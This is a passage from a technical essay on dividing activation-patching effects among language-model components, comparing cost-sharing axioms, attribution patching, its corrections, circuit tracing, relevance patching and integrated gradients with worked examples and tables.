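1. Break the cost function into steps. Any non-decreasing function on the grid is a sum of positive multiples of functions that are 0 at some points and 1 at all the others, and never fall. If C takes only the values 0, 3 and 5, for example, it equals 3 times the function that is 1 wherever C is at least 3, plus 2 times the function that is 1 wherever C is 5. An additive method is therefore settled once we know how it divides each 0-or-1 function.
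2. Give each grid point a weight for each agent. Two 0-or-1 functions have the same sum as their maximum and their minimum, so by additivity their shares have the same sum too. It follows that an agent's share of a 0-or-1 function is a sum of fixed weights over the points where the function is 1.
3. Interpret the weights as a flow. The shares of a 0-or-1 function are non-negative and sum to 1. Using Hall's marriage theorem, a result about matching supplies to demands, Moulin and Vohra show that the weights then describe one unit of flow from (0, …, 0) to d. The flow can split and merge, but it never reduces any agent's amount. The method multiplies the cost increase along each edge of the grid by the flow through that edge and charges the product to one or more agents.
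4. Separate the flow into paths. Any such flow is a weighted average of single paths, so the method is a weighted average of methods that follow one path and charge each cost increase to some agent, though not necessarily to the agent whose amount has just risen.
5. Use the dummy axiom to correct the charges. Consider a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when agent j's amount reaches a certain level and depends on nothing else. Everyone else is a dummy, so j has to pay all of it. Each path passes that level in a step that raises j's amount, so the method must charge that step to j. The same argument works for every agent and every level.

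When every demand is a single unit, the grid is a cube, and its paths are the orders in which an experimenter can patch the components. This is the case when every activation is either fully corrupted or fully clean. If patching more components also never lowers the output, the two axioms leave a researcher only the choice of how to weight the orders. Equal weights give the Shapley value.

Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) gives a direct proof for amounts that vary continuously, where the routes can be curves and the average can include infinitely many of them.

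### Outputs that can fall

Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks as it stands. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that it assumes cost functions that never decrease and have continuous derivatives, and shares that are never negative. Some researchers had used the theorem to claim that one method is unique for neural networks without checking these assumptions.

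The gap matters because a route may double back once negative shares are allowed. Take F = x₁x₂ with changes of 1, and move the two components once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0). Component 2 gains 1 when it rises while component 1 is clean, component 1 loses 1 when it falls while component 2 is clean, and the other two moves change nothing. If the route then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1), component 2 gains another 1. The final shares are −1 and 2, and each extra lap moves one more unit of credit from component 1 to component 2. This method satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy, as every path method does, but it is not an average of routes that only move forwards, because any such average would give both components non-negative shares here.

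Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity, under which no component gets a negative share if the output never falls as components move from corrupted to clean. With this axiom added, the theorem holds for networks with continuous derivatives. The proof adds a steep enough linear function of the activations to F that the sum never falls, so Friedman's theorem applies to it. The linear part has unambiguous shares, so it can be subtracted at the end. They extend the result to networks with kinks, such as those using ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), as long as the routes cross the kinks and do not run along them.

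The extra axiom seems reasonable for patching. If restoring heads can only help the model answer "Mary", a negative share for one of them would be hard to interpret. But the axiom excludes some methods that researchers use. Lundstrom and colleagues note that when an experimenter moves a network's input along a straight line, the activation of an internal neuron can rise and then fall, so a method that tracks the neuron's activation follows a path that doubles back.

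### Rules about the size of a change

Additivity and dummy still leave a huge family of methods, since any weighting of forward routes will do. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, study four further rules, each of which concerns the size of the demands:

- Scale invariance: measuring component j in a different unit changes no share. If G(x) = F(x₁, …, xⱼ/c, …, xₙ) for some c > 0, then dividing G with a change of c·dⱼ gives the same shares as dividing F with a change of dⱼ.
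- Demand monotonicity: if F never falls as xᵢ rises, then increasing dᵢ while the other changes stay fixed never reduces yᵢ.
- Average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods: if F depends only on the total, so that F(x) = c(x₁ + … + xₙ), the shares are proportional to the changes, and yᵢ = F(d) · dᵢ/(d₁ + … + dₙ).
- Upper bound for homogeneous goods: in the same case, yᵢ ≤ c(n·dᵢ), the total cost if everyone demanded as much as agent i.

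The case for requiring scale invariance is strong for neurons. If we double the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron and halve its outgoing weights, its activation doubles but the network computes the same function. A share that changes as a result depends on an arbitrary choice of parameters. The case is weaker for the outputs of attention heads, because all heads write into the same residual stream and their lengths are at least in the same unit. Sun and Sundararajan use a stronger version, affine scale invariance, which also requires shares to stay the same when a variable's zero point moves.

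Demand monotonicity requires that a head's share be no smaller in a second experiment where its clean activation lies further from the corrupted one in the same direction, provided that movement in that direction never lowers the output. In economics, the rule stops agents from cutting their bills by demanding more. That reason doesn't apply to heads, but it would still be hard to make sense of a head getting less credit because its activation moved further.

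Goods are homogeneous when only their total matters. Two neurons with identical output weights are an example, since later layers receive only the sum of their activations. Average-cost pricing gives each neuron credit in proportion to its change in activation, which can conflict with the upper bound. Suppose a total change of t has effect c(t) = t², and the two activations rise by 1 and 5, so the joint effect is 36. Average-cost pricing gives the neuron with the smaller change 6. The upper bound limits it to 4, the whole effect if both neurons had changed by only 1, so no method can satisfy both rules.

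### Serial cost sharing

*Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) had already described a method that respects the upper bound for a single good. The method orders agents from lowest demand to highest. The first agent, with demand d₁, pays 1/n of the cost of supplying d₁ to all n agents. The second pays the same amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost of raising everyone but the first agent to the second agent's demand, d₂, and so on.

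With c(t) = t² and changes of 1 and 5, the neuron with the smaller change gets half of 2² = 4, or 2. The other neuron gets 2 plus the whole increase from 4 to 36, or 34. If the larger change were 50 instead of 5, the first neuron's share would still be 2. Under average-cost pricing, its share would rise from 6 to 51.

Moulin and Shenker defend the method partly by how selfish agents would choose their demands under it, an argument with no counterpart in patching. The path the method follows does apply to patching. In the general version for different goods, all components move away from their corrupted values at the same absolute speed, and each stops when it reaches dᵢ. Only the components with the largest changes are still moving in the last part of the path, so they receive all the credit for that part.

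### Three methods and four rules

Besides serial cost sharing, the relevant methods are Aumann-Shapley and the random-order methods. Aumann-Shapley moves all components along the straight line from corrupted to clean activations, so they start and finish together. Random-order methods move one component at a time along the edges of the cube and average over orders with fixed weights. Shapley-Shubik is the random-order method that weights all orders equally.

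Friedman and Moulin show that, among methods that satisfy additivity and dummy, only the random-order methods satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Only serial cost sharing satisfies both demand monotonicity and the upper bound, and only Aumann-Shapley satisfies both scale invariance and average-cost pricing. No other combination of these four rules is compatible with additivity and dummy.

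| | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Average-cost pricing | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order, including Shapley-Shubik | yes | yes | no | no |
| Aumann-Shapley | yes | no | yes | no |
| Serial cost sharing | no | yes | no | yes |

(As Sun and Sundararajan state it, the result for random-order methods also needs the shares to be continuous when a demand is close to zero.)

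The paths explain much of this table. Changing a component's unit stretches the space of activations along one axis. Straight paths stay straight and paths along edges stay on edges, but components that moved at equal speeds no longer do. Friedman proves more generally that averages of scale-invariant paths generate all scale-invariant methods, and that averages of demand-monotonic paths generate all demand-monotonic methods.

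Random-order methods are demand monotonic because component i's share is an average of differences between F with xᵢ = dᵢ and F with xᵢ = 0. If F never decreases as xᵢ increases, none of these differences shrinks as dᵢ grows. However, these methods violate average-cost pricing. For c(t) = t³ and changes of 1 and 2, component 1 adds 1 if it goes first and 27 − 8 = 19 if it goes second. Shapley-Shubik averages the two orders and gives shares of 10 and 17, while average-cost pricing gives 9 and 18.

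Aumann-Shapley can break demand monotonicity when returns diminish. Let F = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which never decreases as either variable grows, and suppose component 1 changes by d₁ and component 2 by 1. The slopes of F are constant along any straight line from the origin, so component 1's share is d₁ times its slope, or d₁/(d₁ + 1)². When d₁ rises from 1 to 3, the joint effect grows from 1/2 to 3/4, but component 1's share falls from 1/4 to 3/16. Under Shapley-Shubik, its share would rise from 1/4 to 3/8. Sun and Sundararajan mention that this problem disappears when marginal costs rise with demand, so whether it arises in a language model depends on whether the output saturates.

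Each method can also be derived from other axioms. *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2010) builds on group demand monotonicity, which requires that when several agents raise their demands together, they don't all pay less. A new axiomatisation may justify a method better, but the four rules still conflict, so a researcher who wants additivity and dummy has to give up at least two of them.

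For individual neurons, scale invariance seems the hardest property to give up, which counts against serial cost sharing. That leaves a choice between demand monotonicity and average-cost pricing, and neither is obviously more important for understanding a network. Patching studies can settle part of the matter by convention if they measure each component's movement as a fraction from 0 to 1. Every change then has size 1, so the serial route is the same as the straight line.

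### Consistency

Another rule concerns what happens when some components drop out of the calculation with their shares. Suppose component i is settled. The others then divide

F⁻ⁱ(x) = F(x, dᵢ) − yᵢ(x, dᵢ),

where x now lists only the other components, and yᵢ(x, dᵢ) is the share i would get if they had moved only as far as x. Consistency requires that dividing F⁻ⁱ by the same method give the remaining components the shares they had before.

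For example, let F = x₁x₂x₃, where each variable changes from 0 to 1. Both Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik give each component 1/3. If the first two components had moved only to x₁ and x₂, component 3's share would be x₁x₂/3. Subtracting this from x₁x₂ leaves F⁻³ = (2/3)x₁x₂, and splitting that equally gives components 1 and 2 a third each, as before. Subtracting component 3's final share of 1/3 at every x would not work, because the remaining function would go from −1/3 to 2/3, and the other two components would have a change of 1 to divide instead of 2/3.

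In patching, an inconsistent method would give heads different shares depending on whether a researcher had already accounted for the MLP layers. Friedman shows that Aumann-Shapley, Shapley-Shubik and serial cost sharing are all consistent, so a researcher cannot use consistency to choose between them. Aumann-Shapley and serial cost sharing are each the only consistent additive extension of their two-agent versions, so a researcher who chooses either method for two components has also chosen it for any number. The two-agent version of Shapley-Shubik has several consistent extensions, but only one is scale invariant and treats all agents alike.

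Friedman (1999), in a working paper of the same title, introduces a weaker version of the rule called dummy consistency, under which removing a dummy does not change the other shares, and proves that every additive method that is demand monotonic and dummy consistent is fully consistent. *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* instead assumes consistency as an axiom to characterise Aumann-Shapley pricing, including a version with unequal weights. Economists also use "consistency" for related but different properties, one of which, in *Consistent cost sharing* (2012), links additive methods to rules for rationing a scarce good.

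### One function, three rankings

All path methods agree when F is a sum of one-variable functions. Sun and Sundararajan prove that Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik agree for all starting and final values exactly when F is such a sum plus a multilinear function, which is a polynomial in which no variable has a power above one in any term. Serial cost sharing can differ from both methods on these functions. For example, if F is x₁x₂ and x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ rises from 0 to 2, Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik give each component 1, but serial cost sharing gives the first 1/2 and the second 3/2.

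The function F = x₁²x₂ lies just outside this class. If the two components are neurons whose activations change by 1 and 2, the joint effect is 1² × 2 = 2. The slope of F is 2x₁x₂ in component 1 and x₁² in component 2.

On the straight line, x₁ = t and x₂ = 2t, with t going from 0 to 1. Component 1 gets the integral of 2 · t · 2t = 4t², which is 4/3. Because x₂ changes at rate 2, component 2 gets the integral of 2 · t² = 2t², which is 2/3.

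Under Shapley-Shubik, the component that moves first adds nothing, because F is zero when either variable is zero. The component that moves second adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each component 1.

On the serial route, both components rise together from 0 to 1, and component 2 then continues alone to 2. Component 1 gets the integral of 2 · t · t = 2t², which is 2/3. Component 2 gets the integral of t², which is 1/3, plus 1 for the part where it rises alone, for a total of 4/3.

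| Method | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1 | 1 |
| Serial cost sharing | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Component 1 is twice as important as component 2 by one method, half as important by another and equally important by the third. All three methods satisfy the completeness, additivity, dummy, symmetry and consistency conditions. Ordinary patching can't be used to choose between them, because it would show only that each component has no effect alone and that the two together have an effect of 2.

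The serial ranking also depends on the unit. If we measure component 2 in units twice as large, its change becomes 1 and the function becomes 2x₁²x₂. Both components now reach their full change at the same time, so the serial route is the straight line. Component 1's share rises from 2/3 to 4/3, and component 2's falls from 4/3 to 2/3. Depending on the unit used for component 2, component 1's serial share can take any value strictly between 0 and 2, while its Aumann-Shapley share stays at 4/3 and its Shapley-Shubik share stays at 1.

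## Linear scores: gradients and models made linear

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, and large models have many components. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers therefore often estimate patching effects instead of measuring them, and treating the model as linear takes the least computation.

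Language models are not linear, so linear scores either do not sum to the joint effect or sum to the joint effect of an altered model.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes a way to score all components with two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted input and save both sets of activations.
2. Compute the gradient of the output measure in the corrupted run, which is the slope of the output with respect to every activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train neural networks, finds all these slopes in one backward pass.
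3. Multiply each component's change in activation by its gradient. For a head, whose output is a vector, multiply entry by entry and add up the products.

score of i = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. Nanda estimates that scoring every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt is about 30,000 times faster this way than by patching.

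If xᵢ again runs from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), the score is the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ at the corrupted end, which estimates the denoising effect. Taking the gradient in the clean run instead gives the slope at the clean end, which estimates the noising effect. The scores match the slopes of F only when the components are all in the same layer, because backpropagation also counts an early component's influence through later ones. For the same reason, the scores of all heads in layer 7 add up to the score of the whole attention layer, but Nanda warns that adding the score of a head in layer 7 to that of a head in layer 8 does not work.

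Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the idea to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component's input. An edge's score is the change in the first component's output times the gradient at the second component's input. Deleting the lowest-scoring edges leaves a circuit. On average across their tasks, this method recovered circuits better than existing automated methods, which relied on activation patching.

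Nanda compared the scores with measured effects for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The scores matched the effects closely for the outputs of individual heads but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear approximation works best for small changes. The model normalises the stream before each layer, so the size of a change matters relative to the rest of the stream, and replacing the entire stream is a very large change.

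### Which axioms the scores satisfy

Attribution patching is additive because the slope of F + G is the slope of F plus the slope of G. It satisfies the dummy axiom because a component that never changes the output has a slope of zero everywhere. It also satisfies symmetry and scale invariance.

These scores fail completeness because they sum to what the joint effect would be if F kept its initial slope throughout the change. That sum equals the actual joint effect for changes of every size only if F is linear. In Sun and Sundararajan's example of a firm buying abroad, scores of this kind, with slopes taken at the final values, summed to 130.5, while the actual rise was 86.

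The two toy cases give these scores:

| | F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) | F = x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the corrupted end | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient at the clean end | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 1 |

These scores all equal the effects of denoising or noising one head at a time, so the gradient estimates each single effect exactly. But like those effects, the scores don't sum to the joint effect.

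### Two different errors

Attribution patching can therefore be wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can misestimate the effect of patching one component alone. Even when it estimates each of these individual effects correctly, they may not sum to the effect of patching the components together.

A second-order expansion separates the two. Write gᵢ for the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ and hᵢⱼ for the second derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, both at the corrupted end. Then

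v({i}) = gᵢ + ½hᵢᵢ + higher-order terms

v(N) = Σ gᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼ + higher-order terms,

where the last sum includes each pair of different components once. The score is gᵢ. The component's own second-order term, ½hᵢᵢ, allows for the way F bends as component i moves alone. The cross terms hᵢⱼ are, to second order, the interaction terms of the pairs, and they do not appear in any single effect.

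For example, let F = 3x₁ − x₁² + x₂ + x₁x₂, which has no higher-order terms. The joint effect is 4.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (gᵢ) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| With the own second-order term added | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The plain scores sum to the joint effect only because two errors cancel. They overestimate component 1's single effect by 1 and leave out a cross term of 1. Correcting the first error makes both single effects right but leaves the sum too low by 1. Better estimates of single effects can therefore move the sum further from the joint effect.

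Second derivatives can also miss interactions. Near the corrupted end, min(1, x₁ + x₂) is exactly linear, so all its second derivatives are zero. The function's behaviour there doesn't reveal that the two heads are redundant, because it flattens only once x₁ + x₂ reaches 1.

### Large effects with small scores

The first attempts to repair attribution patching dealt with single effects. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large measured effects but small scores. They recommend ranking components by score and then checking the top of the list with real patching. This removes false alarms, but a component whose score is too low never gets checked. They found two common causes of these misleadingly low scores.

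The first is saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights with softmax, whose output barely changes in response to small changes in its inputs once one position has nearly all the weight. A gradient taken in that state is close to zero, even if the patch would make the head attend elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key (the vectors that a head compares to decide where to attend) and treat only the rest of the model as linear. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

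The second is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. In two of the worst misses that Kramár and colleagues examined, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effects. Their remedy, GradDrop, disrupts the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. It needs one backward pass per layer.

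The combined method, AtP\*, found important components more reliably than plain attribution patching. But it takes absolute values, so its scores are no longer additive. This matters little when searching for components, but it makes the scores unsuitable for dividing an effect among them. Kramár and colleagues also average absolute values over prompts, so a head that raises the output by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores 1, though its average effect is zero.

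### Correcting a component's own effect

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate the missing term ½hᵢᵢ directly. Their correction needs only the product of the Hessian (the matrix of all second derivatives) and the change in activation. A second backward pass, through the gradient calculation, gives this product without computing the full Hessian, which would be far too large for a language model. In their measurements, the corrected scores took just under three times as long as plain attribution patching.

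Zhang and Wang tested a correction for neurons that requires less compute because it uses the known curvature of the neuron's activation function. It produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. It fails because the correction needs the curvature of the whole downstream network, which was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04).

When the change in activation is large, one second-order step can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps, computes a new gradient and correction at the start of each, and adds up the results. If the second derivatives change smoothly, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

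The table shows errors for attention heads. Zhang and Wang take the five heads with the largest measured effects, average the absolute errors of those heads' scores, and divide by the range of measured effects across heads. The output measure is the log-probability of the correct token, and the factual prompts have one random token replaced.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
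|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

In Pythia-410M, the change in activation is so large that one step more than doubles the error. Five steps bring the error only slightly below that of plain attribution patching, and the factual tasks also improve little. Zhang and Wang also tried averaging plain gradients along each head's own path from one activation to the other. With enough points, this average must match the measured effect exactly, yet 35 points left an error of 18.47% on the Pythia task. Something other than the model's curvature probably contributes to that error.

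The correction also provides a warning sign, the reliability score |½hᵢᵢ| / |gᵢ|, which divides the size of a component's own second-order term by the size of its original estimate. When the score is near 1, curvature could change the estimate completely. For Pythia-410M, flagging every component above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. This is good enough for deciding where to use more computation, since correcting a sound estimate does little harm unless the step overshoots.

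In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranks 7th by its measured effect on the IOI task but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score is 1.32, and the one-step correction moves it up to 12th. Without the correction, a researcher who kept the top 20 heads as the circuit would have missed it.

These corrections don't fix the second error. The corrected scores approach the effects of patching each component alone, so even at their most accurate, adding them up has the same problems as adding up single effects. Zhang and Wang leave out the cross terms deliberately, noting that these terms affect joint patches but not a ranking by single effects, and that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure them all is quadratic in the number of components.

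The distinction is easy to lose in an implementation. Zhang and Wang describe saving time on large models by computing one product for all components at once and reading each component's correction from it. But component i's entry in that product is hᵢᵢ plus the cross terms with every other component. In the example above, adding half of each entry to the plain scores gives 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 1. The shortcut gives each component half of the interaction, perhaps without the user intending it, so the scores sum to the joint effect of 4 but no longer estimate the effect of patching each component alone.

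### Learning the errors from a few measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) actually patch a few components, compare the results with the estimates, and use the errors to correct the estimates for the components they did not patch. Their method does not use second derivatives.

This works because many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues measure a sample that includes components with high and low scores, take the median error, and add it to the estimate for every unmeasured component. They use the rest of their measurements on the components with the highest scores. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time only to check the highest scores.

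Errors also recur across prompts, so if attribution patching underestimates a component's effect on one factual question, it tends to underestimate it on the next. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, with no further patching on the new prompts. The initial measurements take a lot of computation, and the researchers project that the method saves computation overall only after a few thousand prompts.

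The single-prompt version divides credit worse than the method it corrects. It violates the dummy axiom because it adds the same amount to every unmeasured component, including any with no effect. The median also breaks additivity, since the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. Zhang and colleagues claim only to estimate isolated effects, and caution that accurate estimates do not show that a circuit will behave as expected when its components are patched together.

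### Freezing attention and normalisation

The other approach is to change the model until linear scores are exact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this at Anthropic to draw what they call attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. A transformer is non-linear in three places, and they deal with each in turn:

- Attention weights depend on the residual stream. They hold the weights at the values the model computed on that prompt, so that each head simply moves and transforms information in a fixed, linear way.
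- Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its own size. They hold the divisor constant.
- MLP layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron. They replace these layers with a trained substitute made of features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to recognisable concepts.

The altered model includes error nodes that correct the substitute's mistakes, so its output on the prompt in question is exactly the same as the original model's.

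Each feature still has a threshold below which it stays inactive, but the total input that it compares with this threshold is now a plain sum. An earlier feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight, and the contributions add up exactly, with no interaction terms. Every share of a feature's input is therefore unambiguous. (These shares divide the whole input on one prompt, measured from zero, not the difference between a clean and a corrupted run.)

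When an attention weight is frozen, whatever changed it gets no credit for that change. Suppose that without freezing, the weight rises from 0.2 in the corrupted run to 0.8 in the clean run, while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.6, a joint effect of 1.4. If the weight is frozen at 0.8, the product rises only from 0.8 to 1.6. The value gets credit for all of this 0.8, and the other 0.6 goes uncredited. If the weight is frozen at 0.2, the product rises by only 0.2.

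Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can leave out the interesting part of a computation. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but omits how the model knew that 1945 was correct. They write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

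The same difficulty would arise in the IOI circuit, where freezing attention would leave the S-inhibition heads with no credit for changing where the name movers attend.

The altered model also matches the original less closely as one moves further from the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges further away. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In the experiments that check individual graphs, they froze attention in the original model too, so those experiments can confirm the contributions in a graph but cannot detect the ones that freezing removed.

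A follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), adds an explanation of the attention patterns to the graphs. A head's attention depends on how well something at one position matches something at another, so the natural unit of credit is a pair of features. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that the number of such pairs grows quadratically. Crediting pairs preserves the interaction instead of dividing it, but produces a much longer list than giving each feature one number.

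### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the gradient. Their method, relevance patching, multiplies each change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks that passes credit backwards from the output by a separate rule for each type of layer. The main rules for transformers are:

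- For normalisation, hold the divisor constant.
- For an activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, hold the factor constant.
- For a gate, which multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, give each number half the credit.
- For attention, hold the weights constant.

These rules leave the model's output unchanged but alter how that output would respond to a change, much as freezing does. The rule for GELU replaces the slope at x with the average slope between 0 and x. This may explain why the coefficients can predict the effect of a large patch better than the gradient, since the slope at a single point may differ greatly from the average over a long distance.

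The gate rule is a convention for dividing an interaction. For F = x₁x₂, the gradient at the clean end credits each component with the whole product, which counts it twice. Halving both credits gives each component half the product, which is its Shapley value.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say such rules are meant to ensure conservation, meaning that the credit of each layer's inputs sums to the credit of its outputs. This is completeness for activations measured from zero. Relevance patching instead multiplies the coefficients by the difference between two runs, and conservation does not guarantee that those products sum to the joint effect. For example, a gate's two factors might rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and from 1 to 2, like the attention weight and value above. The clean-run gradient gives scores of 1.2 and 0.8, and halving them gives 0.6 and 0.4. These sum to 1, but the product of the two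 factors rises by 1.4.

To test the method, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the names swapped and computed the correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects. In each cell of the table, the first number is the correlation for attribution patching and the second is the correlation for relevance patching.

| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
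|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.230, 0.549 |

The new scores are much better for MLP layers in the GPT-2 models and require no extra passes. For attention in GPT-2 small, they are slightly worse, and in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, all the correlations remain modest. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule in these experiments, so credit could still flow through changes in attention, as the IOI task requires.

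The test gives little evidence about how well the methods divide a joint effect. It compares the scores with single effects, and doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The test also uses name swapping as its corruption, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in GPT-2 small under that corruption, so the methods had little to divide in that model.

Altering the backward pass does not always make scores more accurate. Zhang and Wang compared GIM, which changes how gradients pass through softmax, with plain attribution patching on 13 tasks. GIM's scores for individual heads had larger errors on 12 of them.

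Different ways of making a model linear also lead to different components. Li and Subramani scored the components of five language models with relevance patching and with EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between the corrupted and clean inputs. On the same example, the two sets of scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. When they turned the scores into circuits for the same task, the two circuits shared 23% of the components found in either one. Circuits for two different tasks, both scored with EAP-IG, shared 56%. Both methods multiply the same changes in activation by a slope, so they disagree only because they use different slopes.

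## Integrated gradients: crediting components along a straight line

Attribution patching multiplies a component's change by the slope at one end of that change. Integrated gradients multiplies it by the average slope along the straight line from the corrupted to the clean activations, which makes the shares sum to the joint effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to machine learning as a way to attribute a network's output to its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Economists already knew it as the Aumann-Shapley method.

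For internal activations, let a be the clean activations of a set of components in one layer and a′ the corrupted ones, and write F as a function of the activations themselves. Then

share of i = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (a′ + t(a − a′)) dt.

For a head, we again sum over the entries of its output. If xᵢ is the fraction of the way that component i has moved, then component i's share is the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the points (t, …, t).

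### Why the shares sum to the joint effect

Let φ(t) = F(t, …, t) be the change in output when every component has moved a fraction t of the way. By the chain rule,

φ′(t) = ∂F/∂x₁ + … + ∂F/∂xₙ, with every slope taken at (t, …, t).

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the joint effect, φ(1) − φ(0), on the left and the sum of the shares on the right.

The proof also works for functions with kinks, provided the line only crosses them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives max(x₁, x₂) as an example where the proof fails, because the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink, where the slopes do not exist. The toy case min(1, x₁ + x₂) has the same values as max(x₁, x₂) at all four corners, but the line meets its kink only at t = 1/2. Both heads have a slope of 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each gets 1/2.

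For x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is x₂ = t, which averages 1/2, and the slope in x₂ has the same average. Each head therefore gets a share of 1/2 in both toy cases. Credit accumulates mostly early on the line for redundant heads and mostly late for mutually dependent heads, but averaging over the line removes this difference.

The method also avoids the choice between noising and denoising, as long as the set includes everything in the layer that differs between the two runs. The path from clean to corrupted is then the same line in reverse, so switching direction only changes the sign of each share.

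In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. Their formula includes the clean end of the line but not the corrupted end, which affects the result more when m is small. With five points, each head gets 0.6 for x₁x₂, for a total of 1.2, and 0.4 for min(1, x₁ + x₂), for a total of 0.8.

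### Three procedures that share a name

Researchers use the name "integrated gradients" for three different calculations on internal activations, and only one of them divides a joint effect completely.

Zhang and Wang start from the clean run and move one head at a time along its own line, so this recovers only the effect of patching that head alone. In the toy cases it gives 0 and 0 for the redundant heads and 1 and 1 for the dependent ones, as noising does, so the procedure is not complete. It also takes more computation than patching, which needs one forward pass per head. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task. They use the procedure to check the accuracy of estimates of single effects that take less computation.

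The proof above applies when all components of a layer move together, so their shares sum to the effect of patching all of them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, calls a version of this method EAP-IG-activations. The method interpolates separately for each layer, so the compute it needs grows with the depth of the model. Adding shares across layers would count the same effect repeatedly.

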